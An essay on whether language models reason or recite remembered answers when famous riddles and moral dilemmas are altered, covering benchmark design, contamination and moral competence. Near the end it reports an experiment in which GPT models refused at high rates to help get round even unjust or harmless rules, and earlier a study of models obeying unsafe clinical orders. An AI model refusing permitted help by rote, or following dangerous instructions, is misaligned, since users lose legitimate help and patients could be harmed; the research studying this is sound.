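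Mukhopadhyay and colleagues improved the prompt by trying it on benchmark problems and adding rules for the failures they saw. They don't report testing it on a separate set of puzzles, so it is hard to know how well it would work on others. They also don't report how it affected answers to the original puzzles. A rule against using outside knowledge could easily make a model worse at riddles that need it, such as one that relies on the fact that unfed lions starve.

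The hints that Jang's team tried, such as a statement that the question had no typing errors, also helped modestly. They changed Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original competition problems by no more than 3 points either way. A user who thinks of adding such a hint has probably already noticed what is unusual about the question, so the hint would be more useful in a developer's standing instructions, where it would apply to every question.

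### Where the reasoning went wrong

Mukhopadhyay's team also tried to classify the errors so that a prompt could target them. They split each chain of reasoning into steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion. A step is sound if its premise is true and its conclusion is valid. It is a deductive failure if the premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow, a compounded failure if both are wrong, and "fortuitous correctness" if a false premise leads to a correct conclusion. Steps that only restate a clue form a fifth category.

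They then classified the false or inadequate premises. Some misstate the evidence. For example, a reply might say that five lives are at stake when the five people on the track are already dead. Others are true but don't sufficiently support the conclusion, assume something the puzzle doesn't say, carry over an earlier mistake, or rest on an assumption the model derived wrongly. Faulty conclusions inherit a false premise, fail to rule out a wrong option, or contain some other error of logic.

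About half the steps were sound, and between a quarter and a third were deductive or compounded failures. Insufficient evidence was the most common problem among the faulty premises, at 24% to 27% depending on the model, followed by unsupported assumptions. So a model can get many steps right and still reach a wrong answer, because a later step may depend on a failed one.

These figures describe only 50 chains of reasoning, from five small or mid-sized open models on ten riddles. GPT-4o classified them, and it agreed with human markers 71% of the time. More importantly, no category shows whether a step came from the original puzzle, so the classification can't confirm Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' claim that phantom recall and needless elaboration dominate the errors. Malek's team provides better evidence on that point because they looked for leftovers from the original.

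Some of the answers marked wrong may also be reasonable. In one altered riddle, a dog crosses a river on a hot day with heavy rain, without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The researchers rewrote the question to ask whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald, and their answer is that the dog is bald. A person might well miss that, and the altered version is as much of a trick as the original, in which the river is frozen.

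### Mount Sinai's safety reminders

In October 2026 Mount Sinai publicised a study of short safety reminders for medical models. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the reminders reduced harmful choices in 19 of 20 models. Overall, the share of harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%.

The study tests whether a model obeys a dangerous instruction, so it bears only indirectly on altered dilemmas. The researchers gave models a clinical case and an unsafe order, then asked them to choose between harmful and safe actions. The reminders encouraged the models to verify the order or refer it to someone else. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, apparently a preprint of the same study, treats obedience as a separate kind of failure from hallucination or bias. A model can follow an order even when it identifies the order as dangerous,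 whereas a model that overrides parents who have consented is answering a different case from the one it was given.

A general reminder to be careful might make the transfusion error worse. If a model wrongly treats the parents as objecting, a suggestion to refer conflicts to someone else could make it more likely to recommend calling the hospital's lawyers or seeking a court order. A reminder to list what the parents have said would address the mistake more directly. Nobody seems to have compared the two reminders on altered ethics cases.

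Nordqvist reports that when a model answered the same question ten times, all ten answers fell in the same category in 80.4% of cases. In some of the other cases, the model switched between safe and harmful choices. One good answer about a transfusion is therefore weak evidence that the next doctor who asks will get the same advice.

### Do newer models still make the error?

Newer models have generally done better. GPT-4o got 39.7% of Tang's questions right, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.4. On Mukhopadhyay's altered puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the wide gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the Princeton riddles shows that a model's release date is a poor guide to how it will handle altered versions.

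There seem to be no published results on altered riddles or dilemmas for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026, or for their immediate predecessors. We can't infer their results from how well they do on difficult problems, because earlier models made this error on puzzles easier than ones they could already solve. Greater ability alone needn't remove the error, though the newest models may have largely overcome it.

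It is also unclear what kind of training would help. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers or other desired behaviour. Jang and colleagues suspect that this can make a model more likely to use familiar methods even when they don't fit the problem. Qwen2.5-7B solved 51% of their altered competition problems, and all five models that other teams had developed from it by reinforcement learning solved fewer. But two reasoning models built on the larger Qwen2.5-32B outperformed it. The researchers say they haven't identified which part of the training causes the reliance on familiar methods.

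The simplest approach would be to train a model on altered versions. The experiment that trained Llama 3.1 8B on a question about Alice's siblings suggests this has limits, because the model learned that question but still did poorly on a closely related one. A developer who trained a model on a hundred altered dilemmas might fix those hundred and little else. To find out, the developer would have to test the model on kinds of edits the training didn't include.

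### Why published puzzles stop working

Once a model has seen an altered puzzle in training, the puzzle no longer tests whether the model reads the question. The trolley problem with five dead people has been public since May 2024, in cpldcpu's *Misguided Attention* collection, whose licence lets anyone reuse it. People have since discussed the puzzle online and explained why the usual answer is wrong. A model trained on those discussions could memorise that the right answer is to leave the lever alone. Its score would then rise even if it was no better at noticing changed facts.

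Two altered versions of the bridge puzzle in cpldcpu's collection suggest a way to detect whether a model has merely learned that "the trick is to send everyone at once". In both, four people who need 1, 3, 5 and 10 minutes to cross share one torch, and the task is to get them all across within 17 minutes. In one version the bridge holds four people, so they can cross together in 10 minutes. In the other it holds only two, and the fastest possible total is 20 minutes, so the task is impossible. A model that had learned only the trick would solve the first version and fail the second.

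Madur similarly warns that later models may have already seen the 100 moral scenarios, which are public along with the models' replies. The same applies to the Princeton riddles and every other released set. Old sets remain useful for comparing models trained before their publication, but a later model could score high on them either because it reads carefully or because it has seen the answers.

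### What a lasting test would need

A lasting test therefore needs a supply of fresh edits rather than a fixed list. Its designers could publish the originals and the rules for altering them, but keep the altered versions private until they have tested the models. Each original should have several edits that call for different answers, as the bridge puzzle does, so that a model can't succeed by learning that one puzzle always has a catch. For the transfusion case, one edit might have the parents consent, another might make the patient a competent adult who refuses, and a third might make the transfusion unnecessary.

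Tests should also include the original of every altered problem, with the same format and settings. Without the originals, testers might have recommended the 2,000-token limit for Qwen3-32B, which raised its score by 22 points on altered problems but lowered it by 44 on ordinary ones. Likewise, a fix for the transfusion error should leave the model able to advise doctors when a patient's parents really do refuse.

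Testers should repeat each question and report the number of runs, because some results depend on it. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and its runs are independent, it has a 51% chance of being right three times in a row (0.8³) but only an 11% chance of being right ten times (0.8¹⁰). Tang reports the share of questions that each model got right on every run, which was 74% for Opus in thinking mode. That figure would be much more impressive for ten runs than for three.

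Asking the same puzzles repeatedly doesn't make up for having too few of them. Mount Sinai's experiment produced more than 10 million answers, but they came from 601 cases, and 501 of those were variations on 50 templates. If a model solves about half of 100 unrelated puzzles, the margin of error on its score is about 10 percentage points either way. With ten puzzles, it is about 31 points. Comparing two settings on the same puzzles narrows the margin somewhat, but a 3-point gain on 100 puzzles could still easily be due to chance.

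Finally, people should take the same test. Tang describes the questions in *BrainBench* as trivially easy for humans but acknowledges that no formal study has confirmed this. All eight models failed three of the 100 questions on every run. Without human answers, we can't tell whether those questions expose a weakness the models share or are badly worded. Mukhopadhyay's team state that models do significantly worse than people on their altered puzzles, but they report no human score. If most people also failed the riddle about the bald dog, it would make sense to drop it rather than count it as a model error.

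## What do these errors show about a model's grasp of ethics?

A model could stop giving remembered answers without understanding ethics any better, for instance by learning that famous dilemmas are often altered. It could also understand ethics fairly well and still occasionally give a remembered answer. Philosophers therefore distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers for whatever reason, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant facts.

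The distinction is central to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas and ten colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published in Nature in February 2026. Coauthor Joshua May, a philosopher, told the university magazine UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." When parents refuse a transfusion for their child, a model that recommends seeking legal authority performs well. It is competent only if it gives that advice because of the refusal and the danger to the child, so its advice should change once the parents consent.

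### Imitated reasoning

One obstacle to testing competence is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. The training data contains so much moral argument that a model can imitate moral reasoning by reproducing what people wrote about similar cases. When a model gives a thoughtful reply to a well-known dilemma, a reader can't tell from the reply alone whether the model reasoned or copied someone else's reasoning.

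They therefore want adversarial tests. According to May, the questions must be new to the model and designed so that it can't pass by predicting the answer people want to hear. Moore and Gottlieb's *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides about the paper, illustrates the idea with two chess positions that look alike but differ by one pawn, which reverses the tactics. The slides also show a photograph of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans took his cues from the questioner, who tensed and relaxed without meaning to, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

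May adds that each question needs both morally relevant and irrelevant variations. For example, lying to a spouse may be fine when planning a surprise party, but the day of the week is irrelevant.

### A father who donates sperm

Haas and colleagues give the example of a man who donates sperm so that his son and the son's wife can have a child. The donor would be both the child's biological father and its grandfather, and the husband would be its half-brother. The case resembles incest, which appears often in a model's training data, but it lacks the features that make incest wrong. The donor and the wife aren't blood relatives, so the child faces no added risk from inbreeding. They don't have sex, and nobody needs to deceive or pressure anyone.

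A rote reply would call the arrangement incestuous, warn of genetic defects and advise the couple against it. A relevant reply would point out that the donor and the mother are unrelated, and then turn to the difficulties that remain. Does the son feel free to turn down his father's offer? What will the family tell the child? Will the grandfather behave like a parent? Such a reply might still advise against the donation, so a marker has to look at the reasons as well as the verdict. (A model could also approve by rote, reciting that anything is acceptable between consenting adults, and never mention the child.)

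Moore and Gottlieb present two versions of the case. In both, the husband is infertile but doesn't know it. In the first, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it. In the second, the father donates through a licensed clinic "with explicit consent from all parties and full disclosure". A model that condemns both versions as incest is reacting to the theme. It is at least responding to facts that matter if it objects to the pressure and deception in the first version and drops those objections for the second. Its answer might also mention that full disclosure means telling the husband he is infertile.

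A model could tell the two versions in this pair apart by their vocabulary, since "insists" and "hide" signal that something is wrong, while "licensed" and "explicit consent" signal approval. A harder version would keep the licensed clinic and the paperwork but mention in passing that the wife had signed for her husband.

### Finding the facts that matter

*Discerning What Matters*, the 2025 study led by Daniel Kilov, tested whether models can find the relevant facts without such signals, an ability it calls moral sensitivity. The researchers asked members of the public and six models to read short cases, list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and identify any missing information. Other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

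The first experiment used 12 published cases and 590 judges. For the second, with 586 judges, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, so that the important facts sat among unimportant ones. *Discerning What Matters* reports the results as log-odds, written β, with the public's answers set at zero. The chance that a judge prefers a model's answer is 1/(1 + e^−β). GPT-4o's β of 0.33 on the published cases therefore means a 58% chance of beating the human answer. Converted in the same way, the results for identifying the relevant features are:

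| Model | Chance of beating the human answer, published cases | Chance of beating the human answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |

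Four models did better than the public on the published cases, but none did on the new ones, and three did significantly worse. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighing the features of the new cases. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons for the features or in drawing a conclusion. The models were weak at picking out what mattered, and a model fails in the same way when it overlooks the parents' consent.

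The researchers call this a "striking reversal", but both the advantages and the disadvantages were modest. The comparison was also uneven, since the researchers chose the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer. Style may have influenced the judges. Twelve moral philosophers took part in the second experiment, and the answers the researchers selected from them did no better than the public's. Either training in ethics doesn't help with such cases, or the judges couldn't recognise when it did.

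Some of the same researchers have since become more optimistic. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the relevant features of 1,000 generated cases. They then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories and compared the new lists with the originals. Average similarity in meaning was between 0.80 and 0.86 for each model, where 1 is the maximum. Lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.61. The added material therefore seems to have changed little of the lists' content, though it often changed the number of features on them.

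This is good evidence that newer models can ignore distractions. It is little help in judging whether they rely on remembered answers, because every change in the experiment was meant to be irrelevant. A model that listed "the parents' refusal" for the transfusion case regardless of the text would produce the same list each time and get a perfect score. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a model producing generic, template-like content would look perfectly stable while having no sensitivity.

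*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that another pessimistic result came from an unfair comparison. For each dilemma in a test called MoReBench, philosophers wrote a checklist of what a good analysis should contain. Models then wrote open-ended analyses, and on a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 68% and 72% of the checklists. But the philosophers had written checklists, which invite a fuller list of points than an essay does. When Zhu and Lazar asked the three models to write checklists too, the models covered between 83.6% and 89.0%.

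The low scores therefore understated what the models knew. But Mistral 7B, a small early model, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended analyses covered only 54.1%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. Their result also fits the facsimile problem, since a broad list of considerations is easy to assemble from published ethics. The coverage measure doesn't penalize a model for including considerations that don't apply, as models do when they bring up a refusal that never happened.

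### Why agreeing with people proves little

Most tests of moral ability measure only verdicts, not considerations. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, reviewed 69 papers that evaluated models' ethical competence. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the judgements of online workers or experts.

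One weakness of this method is that predicting people's verdicts differs from reasoning about a case. *Discerning What Matters* compares predicting verdicts to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. Nobody would call that system good at maths, because it would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

Snoswell and colleagues also object that when reasonable people disagree, combining their views can produce a position that makes no sense. Suppose three doctors agree that they must respect a patient's refusal only if the patient is both competent and informed. The first doctor thinks the patient is both. The second thinks the patient is competent but not informed, and the third thinks the patient is informed but not competent. Two of the three think the patient is competent, and two think the patient is informed,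 yet two would override the refusal. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

Nearly all the tests also give the model a summary in which someone has already selected the facts that matter. Snoswell and colleagues liken this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. In a doctor's notes, consent may be one line among pages about blood pressure and insurance.

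People's approval of a model's arguments is similarly limited as evidence. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices. They showed no overall preference for those written by humans, and in especially hard moral cases they favoured the machine's. But their agreement also depended on a justification's length, its typing errors and its use of words such as "lives" and "save". The machine's arguments evidently sounded good, which is moral performance, but this doesn't show whether they had anything to do with how the model reached its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers had investigated that connection.

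### What a wrong answer proves

Memorization most weakens the evidence from correct answers to original dilemmas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester thinks a model is equally likely to reason about the transfusion case or to recite a stored discussion of it. If the model would get the original right 95% of the time either way, the tester should still consider both equally likely after seeing a correct answer.

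An altered puzzle distinguishes reasoning from reciting better than the familiar one does. Suppose a model answers the altered puzzle correctly 90% of the time when it reasons and 20% of the time when it recites. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model was reasoning when it gave a wrong answer is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. A wrong answer is therefore strong evidence that the model recited on that occasion, but much weaker evidence that it can't reason about the puzzle.

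Models can fail a logic puzzle in its familiar wording but solve it when the context is changed, which shows that they can have the ability the puzzle calls for and still get it wrong. Similarly, people who say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark usually know that the story is about Noah.

Some critics draw a much broader conclusion from how models work. Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, said in IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning", because a language model generates the most plausible continuation of a prompt. That describes how a model produces text but doesn't settle what the process can achieve. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science. The system can't have recited the proof, since nobody had written one. According to Scott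 Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, considered the proof's central construction entirely new. The proof doesn't show that such a system judges moral cases well, or that it would notice when the five people on the track are already dead, but "it only predicts text" is no longer a good argument that a system cannot reason.

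A model may also respond badly because of how its developer trained it. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd, and breaking them would have harmed nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect, while Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing between the two kinds of rule. Lazar attributes the GPT models' refusals to training that rewards deference to authority, not to an inability to tell the rules apart. If that is right, a fixed response to a type of request can hide an ability much as a remembered answer can.

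This defence has limits. A doctor who could explain the law of consent perfectly but regularly overlooked that the parents had signed the form would not be competent to treat children. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts models' failures on moral cases as evidence against "robust" moral competence. The word "robust" is apt, because an ability that fails whenever a case sounds familiar isn't robust, even if the model shows it in other cases.

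### What a right answer proves

A correct answer to an altered version is better evidence of reasoning than a correct answer to the original. With the same invented numbers, the probability that the model was reasoning rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, after one correct answer. If the test accepts a bare yes or no, and a reciting model would be right half the time by luck, the probability rises only to 64%.

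More questions help only if they rule out different shortcuts, such as memorising the altered version, distrusting anything that looks like a trolley problem, or reaching the right verdict by a bad argument, as o1 did with the chameleons. Ten trolley problems altered in the same way would barely help distinguish a competent model from one using these shortcuts.

An explanation alone doesn't remove the doubt, but testers can check it by changing the fact it cites. If a model writes "the parents have consented, so no court order is needed" but gives the same advice when the parents refuse, their consent can't have determined the advice.

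A student quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's slides asks whether people could prove their own competence by this standard. Many probably couldn't, since people also misreport why they made a judgement and contradict themselves from one case to the next. Lazar answers that other things restrain inconsistent people, such as institutions that hold them accountable and the reactions of those around them. A doctor who ignores a consent form has to answer to colleagues, and perhaps to a court. A chatbot can't lose a licence or anything equivalent, so its answers have to provide more of the evidence that it is competent.

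### Does it matter why a model behaves well?

One could reply that this doesn't matter to a hospital, which needs good advice but no theory of where it comes from. People took aspirin for decades because it worked, before anyone knew how. Nigel Melville, who studies information systems at the University of Michigan, told IBM Think that AI systems can "enrich arguments and human understanding" of moral decisions if people use them well. An AI system can do that without being a moral reasoner, just as a textbook can.

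This argument is strong where the cases are alike and someone has tested the model on a fair sample of them. It also avoids the question of whether a model is capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which no altered dilemma could settle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that some people reserve moral competence for agents capable of all three, and holds that current models don't have it in that sense. A parent in a hospital corridor needs the software to take account of the signed form, whether or not it is concerned.

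A record of good behaviour covers only the kinds of case in it. Two models could each advise on a thousand transfusion cases in which the parents refused, and both could recommend legal action every time. One might do so because a child was in danger and the parents refused treatment, and the other because the text mentioned a child, blood and religion. Their records would be identical and excellent. But the first time religious parents consented, the second model would still recommend legal action, and only someone who knew why each model had given its earlier advice could have predicted the difference.

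Haas and colleagues similarly argue that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Snoswell and colleagues explain that if a model reaches acceptable verdicts, justifies them with the reasons it actually used, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes, people can predict how it will respond to a new consideration and take precautions where it is likely to go wrong.

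Lazar argues that this matters more as AI systems begin to act for people as well as advise them, because they will meet far more situations than anyone can list in advance. In those situations, a user can rely on a model's coherence, meaning that its judgements about different cases fit together. Lazar's group tested coherence with sets of seven statements, each giving more reason to choose it than the one before. Models chose between each of these and 30 unrelated statements, and a coherent model should pick a statement more often as the reasons for it grow. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure, compared with 10% for a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They were less coherent on subjects further from what that training covers, where a user would most need to rely on coherence.

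A model that judges well may still fail to act on its judgment. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and nearly all the research on dilemmas concerns that ability. A model might correctly explain that the parents' consent settles the matter, but still file the request for a court order when put in charge of the paperwork.

May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. Lazar writes that competence in judging a single case described in text "is either solved or solvable". But the evidence for that claim comes from models that kept their lists stable when researchers added noise, and from checklists that small models could also fill. Neither result shows whether a model drops a familiar consideration when the facts no longer support it. A researcher could test this by asking the model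 which fact would reverse its advice, then changing that fact and checking whether the advice reverses.
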